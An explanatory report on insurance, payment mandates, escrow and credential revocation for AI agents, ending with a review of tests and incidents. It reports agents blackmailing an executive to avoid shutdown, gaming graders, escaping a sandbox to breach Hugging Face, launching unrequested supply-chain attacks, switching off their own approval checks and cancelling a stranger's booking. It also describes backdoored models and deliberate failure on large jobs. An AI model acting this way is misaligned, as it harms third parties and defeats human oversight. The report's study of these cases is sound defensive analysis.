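| 0.5 | $27.70 | 64% |
| About 0.79, the highest possible with these distributions | About $34 | About 100% |

In the last row, the larger the job, the riskier it is. This is the same kind of worst case that Glasserman and Yang calculated for banks.

The underwriter's loss from a correlation depends on what it knows about each job's risk. If it knows the true risk, it will charge more for large jobs and still break even. But if it charges every customer for a 15% risk, it collects $16.80 per job and pays out $27.70, so it would lose about $54,000 over 5,000 fully insured jobs without collateral. A loading of 0.64 would cover the gap if customers kept buying at the higher price.

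An underwriter will probably judge a new agent by its record, which may come mostly from small jobs. This does no harm in the simulation, because an agent there fails equally often on jobs of any size. But an agent could also behave well on small jobs and wait for a large one to fail on purpose. Suppose an agent has completed thousands of $50 jobs, the underwriter puts its risk at 1%, and a customer now gives it $100,000. Collateral grows with the size of the job, but the clean record keeps the percentage low. Under the rules in the table above, the provider posts about $13,000 of collateral and the customer pays a premium of $870. If the agent then fails on purpose, the underwriter loses about $86,000.

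The simulation also assumes that job failures are independent of one another. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, criticises systems such as ARS for pricing each action separately and keeping no running total across agents. In Mohammadi's own simulation, fifty purchasing agents receive the same warning of a price rise. Each stays within its own limit of $50,000, but together they expose the company to 2.4 times the loss it is willing to accept.

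A running total kept the company within its limit as long as each purchase was priced correctly. When the shared warning also reduced the recoverable part of each purchase from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, although its records showed no breach. Correcting the prices after the first tenth of the buying rush still left 39% of runs over the limit. An underwriter that covers many agents under ARS would face the same problem, even if it had estimated each agent's usual failure rate perfectly.

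### Whether risk modelling is the bottleneck

Hua and colleagues argue that estimating risk is the hard part, because an underwriter that overestimates it drives away good providers and one that underestimates it goes bankrupt. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* supports this view. Insurers usually begin with limited cover and expand it as claims data accumulate, but the length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims may not apply to current agents. The report recommends testing agents' performance to make up for some of the missing claims data. Its lead author works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in the view that insurers can solve the problem.

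Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tried to improve the estimates by pricing each job from the customer's assets and a record of the agent's actions. On simulated jobs, the average pricing error fell from $17,700 under a flat price to $569. Part of that improvement comes from the simulation's design, because related rules produce both the prices and the losses. Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims to check the results against.

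But to keep their simulated insurer solvent, Xu and colleagues had to charge for the tail (the average loss in the worst 5% of cases) as well as improve its estimates. Suppose one job has a 10% chance of losing $1,000 and another has a 2% chance of losing $5,000. Both have an expected loss of $100, so with a 30% loading, Hua and colleagues would charge $130 for each, ignoring collateral. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $1,000 for the first job and $2,000 for the second. Adding 30% of this tail loss to the expected loss gives premiums of $400 and $700.

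With the heaviest tail charge that Xu and colleagues report, the insurer's premiums covered its claims and running costs 79.8% of the time, up from 4.5%, but fewer customers bought cover. Such a charge would also help with wrong-way risk, but only if the insurer estimated the size of the tail roughly correctly.

Pricing didn't prevent any losses either. On records of 1,000 real coding tasks, the average loss in the worst 5% fell by 72% when a reviewer or a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) stopped risky actions first, but accurate premiums alone left it unchanged. This result is a stronger objection to treating risk modelling as the only bottleneck, because some harm is too large to repair with any premium.

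Xu and colleagues also conclude that an insurer can't properly price a general-purpose agent, because pricing requires a defined role with fixed permissions and a history of similar jobs. They exclude agents that set their own goals or improve themselves.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) links price more directly to authority. Its proposed system compares each action with a safe alternative, prices the difference, and blocks the action if the reserve is too small to support it. An agent with little capital behind it can therefore do little that has lasting effects. The design still depends on setting the price correctly, and the problem of operators trying to game the system is left to a later paper.

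### Who decides whether a job failed

In the simulation, everyone learns the true outcome of each job at no cost. A real evaluator has to work it out from evidence, and Hua and colleagues leave the choice of evaluator to each deployment. For Andy's exchange, a bank receipt is enough to answer most questions. It is much harder to tell whether a trading agent lost money through a mistake, which the policy may cover, or through an ordinary fall in the market. Mao and colleagues count choosing evaluators and preventing collusion as unsolved problems in commerce between agents.

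*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that the parties agree in advance on an arbitrator, standards of evidence and a cancellation period. It adds that people can resolve disputes only at human speed. An agent can take on a hundred more jobs while the first claim against it is pending, so the underwriter may have to decide whether to keep covering it before anyone has ruled on that claim.

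*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a more detailed procedure. The operator posts a bond, and a claim can be settled automatically only if the infrastructure provider has signed the evidence or anyone can check it from public records. Evidence signed by the operator's own software goes to an arbitrator. By that rule, Andy should want the receipt directly from the bank, because the agent might alter it. In tests, the software built for the paper produced only the weaker kind of evidence, which goes to an arbitrator.

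Under their procedure, anyone can challenge an automatic claim by posting a bond. The challenger wins the claimant's bond if the claim is false and otherwise loses their own. If both bonds are $500 and checking the claim costs $50, a challenge pays only if the claim is at least 55% likely to be false. With bonds of $10 and a cost of $8, the challenger would have to be 90% sure, so small false claims may go unchecked. In a simulation where claimants inflated their claims and nobody challenged them, losses were about five times as high as usual.

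Correlated failures can also exhaust the bond. A bond of ten times the largest single payout absorbed bursts of eight failures but not sixteen. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaks and irreversible transfers because nobody can reliably reverse them or measure the harm in advance. Excluding them seems too strict for Andy, since an underwriter can replace a lost $10. It makes more sense for a leaked customer database, because neither procedure has a good remedy for that.

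### Commercial ties and use since publication

Three of the seven people behind ARS work for companies with an interest in payments between agents. Ian Kaufman and Chandler Fang are at t54, a start-up that Fang founded and that publishes the standard's code. Bryan Lim is at Virtuals, and the paper cites that company's escrow procedure for agents as a precedent. The others are at Microsoft Research, Columbia, Google DeepMind and Stanford, and they all write in their own names. These ties are a reason to want independent tests, although anyone can inspect the published rules and rerun the arithmetic.

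When the standard came out, Wenyue Hua told Fortune that it makes user protection "deterministic, not probabilistic" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). The payment rules are deterministic once an evaluator has ruled on the job, but the evaluator can be wrong and the underwriter can run out of money, as it did in the simulation. Fang was more cautious and called the paper a first step, with the detailed risk models still to come.

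Bindschaedler and colleagues, Mohammadi, and Xu and colleagues all cite the standard, but none repeats its simulation or reports a business using it. The first two papers share an author, Laurent Bindschaedler, so their criticisms are not fully independent. But their objections do not depend on the failure rates Hua and colleagues chose. A business could test the objections on real jobs by recording each job's size, its outcome and what other agents were doing at the time.

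## Spending mandates, revocable credentials and escrow in live payment systems

The Agentic Risk Standard relies on other protocols to prove that a customer approved a purchase and to move the money. By September 2026, developers had published specifications and code for several of these protocols, and some were carrying real payments. But the developers have released far more about how the protocols' checks are designed than about how well they have worked.

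### One purchase through AP2

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), designed to let merchants and payment companies check what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Its first version used three signed documents called mandates. An intent mandate set the conditions under which an agent could buy something while the user was away, a cart mandate recorded the user's approval of specific items, and a payment mandate covered the payment itself.

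Version 0.2 of AP2, which was current in August 2026, replaced the intent and cart mandates with a single checkout mandate. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, checkout and payment mandates can each be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, much as the intent mandate did, while a closed mandate approves a specific purchase. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards.

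In the documentation's example, a user wants an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers while she is away. Before she leaves, the agent drafts an open checkout mandate that names the shoe and the shop, and an open payment mandate that allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows her both mandates. After she confirms, for example with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs them with her key. The company that provides the agent can sign with its own key instead, but then every merchant has to trust that company. The mandates expire after an hour. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the matching private key.

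The agent then finds the sneakers for $199. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the item and price, and the agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for it. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks them and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts. If the user is present, she can approve the closed mandates herself.

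| Limit | In the example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Items and quantity | One pair of a named shoe | Merchant |
| Recipient | One named shop | Merchant, credential provider and, if involved, the card network |
| Amount | Up to $200 | Credential provider and, if involved, the card network |
| Time | One hour | Every company that verifies a mandate |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code, not a language model, to make these checks. A company that doesn't recognise one of the limits in a mandate must refuse the purchase. The protocol assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

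The numeric limits are an improvement because software can compare a price with a number far more reliably than with a sentence. open-experiments' *AP2 Integration*, a third-party document, describes an early intent mandate that has separate fields for the merchant and expiry date but puts the price limit in a sentence: "Buy concert tickets under $500, close to stage". Version 0.2 still has no standard field for "close to stage", but a merchant that is unsure can ask the user to confirm.

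The division of roles leaves some gaps, though these are inferences. The merchant checks the items but also profits from the sale, so a dishonest merchant could accept an order for the wrong shoes. The credential provider might not notice because it normally sees only the payment details. The $200 limit would still hold, and the user would have a signed mandate as evidence in a dispute. AP2 also lets one company take several or all of the roles. If the company that runs the agent also checks the agent's payments, those checks are not independent.

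AP2 also relies heavily on the agent's own software to stop it from using a mandate twice. The software must not sign another purchase until a receipt shows that the previous one failed. Payment companies may reject duplicates, but they don't have to. An agent that bypassed its signing software might therefore use the $200 mandate to buy five pairs of sneakers for $995. For planned repeat purchases, a mandate can include a total budget, and whoever enforces that budget has to keep a running total.

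The August documentation also gives no unit for the total budget. It states the limit on a single payment in cents, so $200 appears as 20,000, but its example of a total budget is 1000.00. If one company writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another reads the number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. The developers can easily correct this, but an operator should test a limit with a payment that exceeds it before relying on it.

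### A chain of credentials from bank to agent

*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), which Mastercard developed with Google, is a similar specification that was still at draft version 0.1 in April 2026. It uses a chain of credentials, each naming the key that can sign the next.

| Credential | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's identity and card | Credential provider | The key of the user's device | About a year |
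| Spending mandate | User's device | Spending limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Purchase | Agent | Final payment details for the network, and checkout details for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $300 on a racket and some balls at Tennis Warehouse. The agent can choose the items and sign for a $280 purchase, but it can't raise the limit to $3,000, because that requires the user's signature. If the user is present and approves the exact purchase, the agent can only forward her approval, which lasts about 15 minutes.

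Software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are for information only, so an agent that bought a racket of the wrong size could pass every check. According to an individual's draft on the website of the IETF, an internet standards body, these limits also do not make a purchase conditional on circumstances at the time. If the user breaks her arm a week after approving the racket, a 30-day mandate would still let the agent buy it.

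### Payment with and without escrow

AP2 and Verifiable Intent establish what an agent may buy but do not move the money. Mao and colleagues describe how x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, does this by extending HTTP, the web's basic protocol. When an agent requests a paid service, such as a data feed, the server replies with the code "402 Payment Required" and payment instructions. The agent pays and sends the request again.

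x402 does not hold the payment in escrow, so the agent pays before it knows whether the data are any good. This makes sense for a one-cent request, since an evaluator would cost more than the possible loss. But an agent that makes a million such requests spends $10,000, so its operator has to limit the total in the agent's wallet.

Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol has an option for repeated purchases in which the agent opens a session with money in escrow and signs vouchers as it uses the service. If the escrow holds $20, the agent should be able to lose no more than $20 in that session. An agent that can open new sessions freely has no such limit on its total spending.

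In March 2026, developers proposed ERC-8183, a standard for larger jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. A client puts the payment in escrow, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. Optional add-ons called hooks can introduce other rules, such as payment in stages. If the evaluator colluded with the provider, the client could lose the whole payment. Mao and colleagues include such collusion among twelve routes of attack but consider the evidence for it more speculative than for most of the others.

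Cryptography may be able to replace the evaluator for some digital goods. Taylor, Gerhart and Thyagarajan (2026) point out in *How To Make Delegated Payments on Bitcoin* that AP2 doesn't ensure that the buyer gets the goods if and only if the seller gets paid. Their method links the two through a group of intermediaries, who never learn the secret that the buyer is paying for. In tests of a prototype with up to 30 intermediaries, the calculations took milliseconds or less. The method could suit the sale of a decryption key, but it can't determine whether a market report is worth its price.

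ERC-8004 is another Ethereum proposal, and sources disagree about what it does. Mao and colleagues say it provides spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* and Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) instead describe registries, which Moonbeam says contain agents' identities, reputations and validation results. If the second description is right, ERC-8004 alone would not cap an agent's spending.

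### Who should receive a forfeited bond

Moonbeam, which plans to sell guarantees for agents' work, reported on 7 September 2026 that ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 were still drafts, although both were live on several blockchains. In the public discussion of ERC-8183, developers had largely agreed that providers should post a bond but had not settled what should happen to a forfeited bond.

The designs under discussion would burn the bond, destroying the money. Moonbeam argues that it should instead go to the client, up to the amount of damage an adjudicator finds, because burning it does nothing to repair the client's loss. Moonbeam adds that clients would be more willing to hire unknown agents if the bond repaid them for bad work, and that the cap would stop anyone from profiting by being cheated.

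The cap works only if the adjudicator estimates the damage correctly. A client who persuades the adjudicator that an $80 loss was $150 makes a $70 profit. Burning the bond removes this reason to lie. For the same reason, Becker and Stigler's bond is safer when the employer can't keep it.

Paying a forfeited bond to the client also allows a new fraud if one bond covers several jobs. To recover its bond before cheating a real client, a provider could deliberately fail a job for a second agent that it secretly owns. Moonbeam's design appears to prevent this by requiring a deposit for each job that exceeds the job's value.

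The two sides could also split the bond, although this compromise is an inference. Suppose a provider posts a $150 bond and gains $120 by doing $80 of damage. If it pays the client $80 and gets the other $70 back, it still profits by $40. If the $70 is burned instead, the client is still fully compensated and the provider loses $30 overall. Moonbeam has a commercial interest in the outcome and had not yet deployed its own escrow contracts when it published its case.

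### How long a cancelled credential still works

An operator who notices misuse will want to cancel the agent's credential before it expires. If the agent uses short-lived tokens, the operator can stop issuing new ones, and the agent can spend only until its current token expires. This limit holds even if a cancellation message never reaches the merchant.

A session key is a temporary key that the owner of a blockchain wallet authorises with the main key, with limits on recipients, amounts and time. The owner cancels it by sending an instruction to the blockchain, but the key works until the network records that instruction. On some networks, an agent could see the pending instruction and pay a higher fee to get its own payments processed first. The operator should therefore assume that the agent can spend whatever remains of the key's allowance.

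An issuer can publish a cancellation list of credential numbers, which merchants or payment companies download periodically. They may accept a credential that was cancelled after their last download. They could instead check each credential online, but if the checking service goes down, they must either refuse honest purchases or risk accepting cancelled credentials.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, but its specification mostly doesn't cover cancellation. EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, has proposed a shared service that could track whether a mandate is still active and how much the agent has spent. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, this would give all the companies involved a common reference. It might also prevent an agent from spending the same budget through several companies that don't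 compare records.

The interval in which an agent can keep spending resembles the margin period of risk, although the comparison does not appear in any of these specifications. The possible loss is again the spending rate times the delay, capped at the agent's remaining budget. The delay starts at the last check that found nothing wrong. If software limits an agent to $20 a minute, the possible loss grows by $20 with each minute of delay until it reaches that cap.

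| Stage | Longest delay | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse begins just after an hourly check | 60 minutes | $1,200 |
| A person confirms the problem and cancels the credential | 10 minutes | $200 |
| Payment companies download the new cancellation list | 15 minutes | $300 |
| Payment tokens issued just before the download expire | 5 minutes | $100 |
| Total | 90 minutes | $1,800 |

Downloading the list every minute would reduce the possible loss by $280, while checking the agent every ten minutes would reduce it by $1,000. Faster cancellation helps less than faster detection if nobody notices the misuse for an hour. A holding period would help more, because the operator could also cancel payments that were still waiting.

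Delay increases an operator's exposure faster than a bank's. Market prices can move in either direction, so in the earlier margin example, doubling the close-out time from ten days to twenty raised the initial margin by only 41%. An agent that steals at a steady rate takes twice as much in twice the time. If nothing limits its rate, it can spend the whole budget in one payment, and cancellation afterwards is useless.

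The last credential in Verifiable Intent expires after five minutes, but this gives little protection against the agent itself, which can sign new ones for as long as the user's mandate lasts. At $20 a minute, the agent could spend $28,800 in 24 hours or $864,000 in 30 days unless a budget or a cancellation stopped it. The five-minute limit mainly protects against a thief who copies a single purchase credential. Shorter mandates would protect the user better, but she would have to approve new ones more often.

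### Failures that pass every check

In their survey, Mao and colleagues describe several ways a valid payment can still do harm. An agent may reason correctly but then convert units incorrectly. A developer may unknowingly train a model on poisoned data. The model then behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, when it makes the trade an attacker wants. Either payment could carry a genuine signature and stay within the agent's limits.

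An attacker can also exploit an honest agent's order. Suppose an agent has permission to buy $1,000 of a crypto token. An attacker who sees the pending order buys first, pushes the price up by 5%, and sells as soon as the agent has bought. The agent receives tokens worth about $952 at the original price. It can protect itself by setting a maximum price, but if the maximum is too low, many honest trades will fail when the market moves quickly.

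Mao and colleagues, like Mohammadi, warn that checks on individual agents can't prevent harm that many agents cause together, such as a price crash when they all react to the same false news. They recommend automatic trading halts and a greater variety of models. They also describe an attack in which agents negotiate payments that evade US anti-money-laundering reporting rules.

Ordinary shopping has the same weakness, although the survey does not give this example. An agent with a $200 limit might pay $199 for sneakers that another approved shop sells for $150. The mandates would be valid, and the payment records would show a successful purchase. If the agent did this for 1,000 users, they would overpay by $49,000 in total, with every purchase within its limit. AP2's developers accept that an agent may choose badly and rely on the limits to contain the damage.

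The survey by Mao and colleagues, which drew on 142 academic papers, protocol documents, industry reports and other works, shows that these failures are possible. It did not measure how often agents fail in any live system.

### What is in use, and what a clean record can show

These systems are at different stages of development, and some announced features do not exist yet. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reported that the tools connecting Verifiable Intent to Mastercard's own agent payment service were still to come.

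| System | Main function | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Checks purchases against a user's limits | Version 0.2 and sample code, August 2026 |
| Verifiable Intent | Passes limits from user to agent | Draft 0.1 and reference code, April 2026 |
| x402 | Sends payments | In early use but not standardised, early 2026 |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Sends payments, with escrow for sessions | Live, early 2026 |
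| ERC-8183 | Holds payment for a job | Draft, live on several blockchains, September 2026 |
| ERC-8004 | Records identity and reputation | Draft, live on several blockchains, September 2026 |

There is little good data on how widely these systems are used. The developers of ERC-8183 observed more than $3 million in payments made between agents without escrow or verification on one platform, Virtuals. Mao and colleagues warn that nobody has audited the figure. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of British financial firms used AI, but it covered AI of every kind and found few fully autonomous uses.

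Moonbeam quotes a participant in the ERC-8183 discussion who counted 12 requests for a resolution among 96,475 registered agents, or about one for every 8,000. This could mean that few jobs go wrong, that most registered agents never work, or that clients don't bother to ask. Moonbeam favors the last explanation and argues that people skip any optional check. These figures don't measure the fraud rate or total losses, so they can't show whether the controls reduce either.

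Even much better records would reveal little about rare, deliberate failures at high exposure. Suppose a payment company has processed a million agent purchases without any misconduct, and only 20 of them were for more than $50,000. If every purchase carried the same independent risk, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in a million. The expected loss on a $50,000 purchase would then be at most about 15 cents.

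But if agents behave differently when more money is at stake, only the 20 large purchases are informative. They rule out only failure rates above about 14%, so the expected loss on each $50,000 purchase could still be as high as $7,000. This bound assumes that the 20 purchases were independent. If the same model made all of them, they may provide little more evidence than a single purchase would.

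## Tests and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

A payment company may wait years for enough large purchases to show how agents behave when a lot of money is at stake. Researchers can learn sooner by giving agents money or access in a test and changing one condition at a time. For anyone copying a credit control, the most important conditions are how much authority the agent has, which bears on whether agents carry wrong-way risk, and whether it believes someone is watching, which bears on how far an operator can trust test results.

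### Agents that manage money or face a temptation

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave AI models a simulated vending-machine business with $500 in cash and a fee of $2 a day. The models had to order stock, set prices and avoid running out of money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful, finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs but only $476 in its worst. In one run it decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures were errors, and nobody had tempted the models to steal. Every run started with $500, so the results can't show whether an agent with more money makes worse errors.

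In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio and gave it an illegal tip about a merger. GPT-4 was more likely to trade on the tip when the prompt described a low risk of discovery and a large gain. A rational depositor in the models of bonds would behave the same way. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and it could not keep any of the money.

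*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on whether agents behave differently in tests. Claude Opus 4 handled email at a fictional company and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else in a run may have affected both the belief and the blackmail.

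Models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed them 1,000 transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. An agent that fails 6.5% of the time in a recognisable test may therefore fail more than eight times as often in real use.

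None of these four studies gave otherwise identical agents different amounts of money or access, so they don't show whether misconduct rises with authority. If misconduct occurred in 1% of runs with a $1,000 limit and 5% of runs with a $100,000 limit, a direct test with about 280 runs at each limit would detect the difference 80% of the time.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release, published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. AISI placed a pre-release version among simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed a supply-chain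 attack, meaning that it tampered with software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task. However, the test ran without the filters that OpenAI uses to stop hacking, so the rates don't describe the version that customers use. The test also compared two models rather than two levels of authority.

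The models ranked in the opposite order in a simulation of 54,218 other tasks. Socket, a security company, reports 34 serious misalignment flags for Astra, about one per 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol. An operator who chose Astra on that basis and used it in a setting like AISI's would have picked the model that attacked 4.6 times as often. Some flagged agents had also widened their own authority. One enabled every action available to it and turned off the approval requirement. An operator who calculated exposure from the original permissions would underestimate it in such a case.

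In August, AISI reported unrequested actions by AI agents against real people and organisations. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* reports 19 such actions in 122 runs, so they occurred in at most 16% of runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to accept the code. AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

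According to an AISI explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. Willison found their behaviour unsurprising given that AISI had also disabled the filters. IT Brief UK reports that the institute thinks the main case arose because the agent kept pursuing its assigned objective. That is evidence of excessive persistence, which can occur without an agent having aims of its own.

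### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research also investigated. They reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents sent one another, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

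The agents had permission to attack practice programs inside a closed environment without direct internet access. Each had to use one specified flaw to obtain a secret code called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and copied four private code repositories.

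The material they reached included five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an earlier run, and OpenAI's on-call staff let it continue |
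| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, shuts it down and revokes their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
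| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |

OpenAI took nine days to make that connection after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The agents went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of 2.7 a minute.

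### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face initially believed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this was the main motive. About 30 mainly sought solutions or other agents' records.

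Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion when it let them reason for longer. This is the closest either investigation comes to varying the agents' authority. But an agent with a constant small chance of misbehaving at each step will misbehave more often in a longer run. OpenAI would have to compare the rates per step to show that a bigger reasoning budget made agents more willing to break the rules.

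Opportunity had a clearer effect. After one agent using the message board showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board attacking the company rose from about 20% to over 90%. They joined immediately rather than waiting for a larger gain, so the attack is weak evidence that agents time their failures strategically.

The agents also believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI used no such check. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags and could have submitted them for a perfect score. Instead, they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the imagined check, which led to the attack. Agents falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small experiments.

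This is a problem for the deterrence rule in *AgentCity*, which allows a smaller stake when the chance of detection is higher. The rule assumes that this chance is fixed, but these agents tried to lower it when they expected a check, and did more damage than they would have if they had expected none.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, but none reported the attack to a human. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, although the agents often tried to evade automated checks.

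The evidence therefore supports knowing, collective cheating on a test, but not scheming in the stronger sense of a hidden plan to gain power or harm the operator. The investigators caution that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised infrastructure during the same evaluation. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI provides to customers. OpenAI stands to benefit from this result, which shows only that the instructions and software matter in this test. Still, a deposit could not plausibly have reduced the rate nearly as much, because the agents owned no money.

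### Which financial controls would have limited the attack

The comparisons with financial controls from here on are inferences. A spending cap would have done little at Hugging Face, because the agents needed access and computing time more than money. A limit on computing time would have been more useful, since some agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

The agents could lose a passing score. One abandoned a risky experiment on the scorer because it might have made the agent fail its own task. Others looked for agents that were nearly out of budget or thought they had already disqualified themselves, and persuaded them to run such experiments. Like Shavell's firm with no assets, these volunteers had little left to lose. Some agents gave up a real chance of passing to help the rest. A stake larger than what one agent could gain would not have deterred an agent that also valued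 the gains of hundreds of others.

OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet three days later by another route. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably ended them unexpectedly. The attack then slowed markedly, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. This one shutdown is weak evidence that stopping agents works better than revoking their credentials, partly because the agents were also turning away from Hugging Face by then. But it suggests that an operator should be able to stop a whole group of agents as well as cancel the credentials it knows about.

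A single limit shared by all the agents would have suited this attack best. OpenAI treated the agents as isolated, but most of them ran on one model and all of them could reach the same software service, so a bank would have counted them as connected counterparties. OpenAI could have capped the group's total use of that service and suspended every agent when the total reached the cap. A trigger alone isn't enough, because people received the 27 June alert and let the activity continue, as also happened at Credit Suisse.

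Many companies couldn't apply such a limit today because they don't know which agents they are running. *Do You Know Who Pays If Your AI Agent Goes Rogue?* (Segram, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only about one organisation in five kept a real-time inventory of its agents.

### Misconfigured tests, mistaken payments and a lost gym place

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to errors in the tests' setup. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging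 Face breach* (2026).

Other incidents happened in ordinary use. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have prevented 99.6% of that loss if the bot could not repeat the transfer.

An American entrepreneur asked an agent to find him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated on his behalf and agreed, without authority, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru* recounts the case, which The New York Times reported in March. A cap on payments might not have prevented this, because no money had to move when the agent made the promise. The entrepreneur needed a cap that also counted commitments, much as a bank counts credit it has promised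 but not yet paid out.

In Melbourne, a man asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' places. It cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and then could not restore that booking. SC Media's commentary treats the incident as a case where the gym had a rule but its software did not enforce it. The harm was trivial, but the person harmed had never agreed to deal with the agent.

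| Incident | Failure that the evidence supports | Control most likely to have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Knowing attempt to cheat on a test | Shared limit on the group, with power to stop every agent |
| AISI's 19 unrequested actions | Excessive persistence, with internet access allowed | Revocation, if staff watched the agents live |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | Misconfigured tests | None, because the breaches went undisclosed for so long and the tests needed better isolation |
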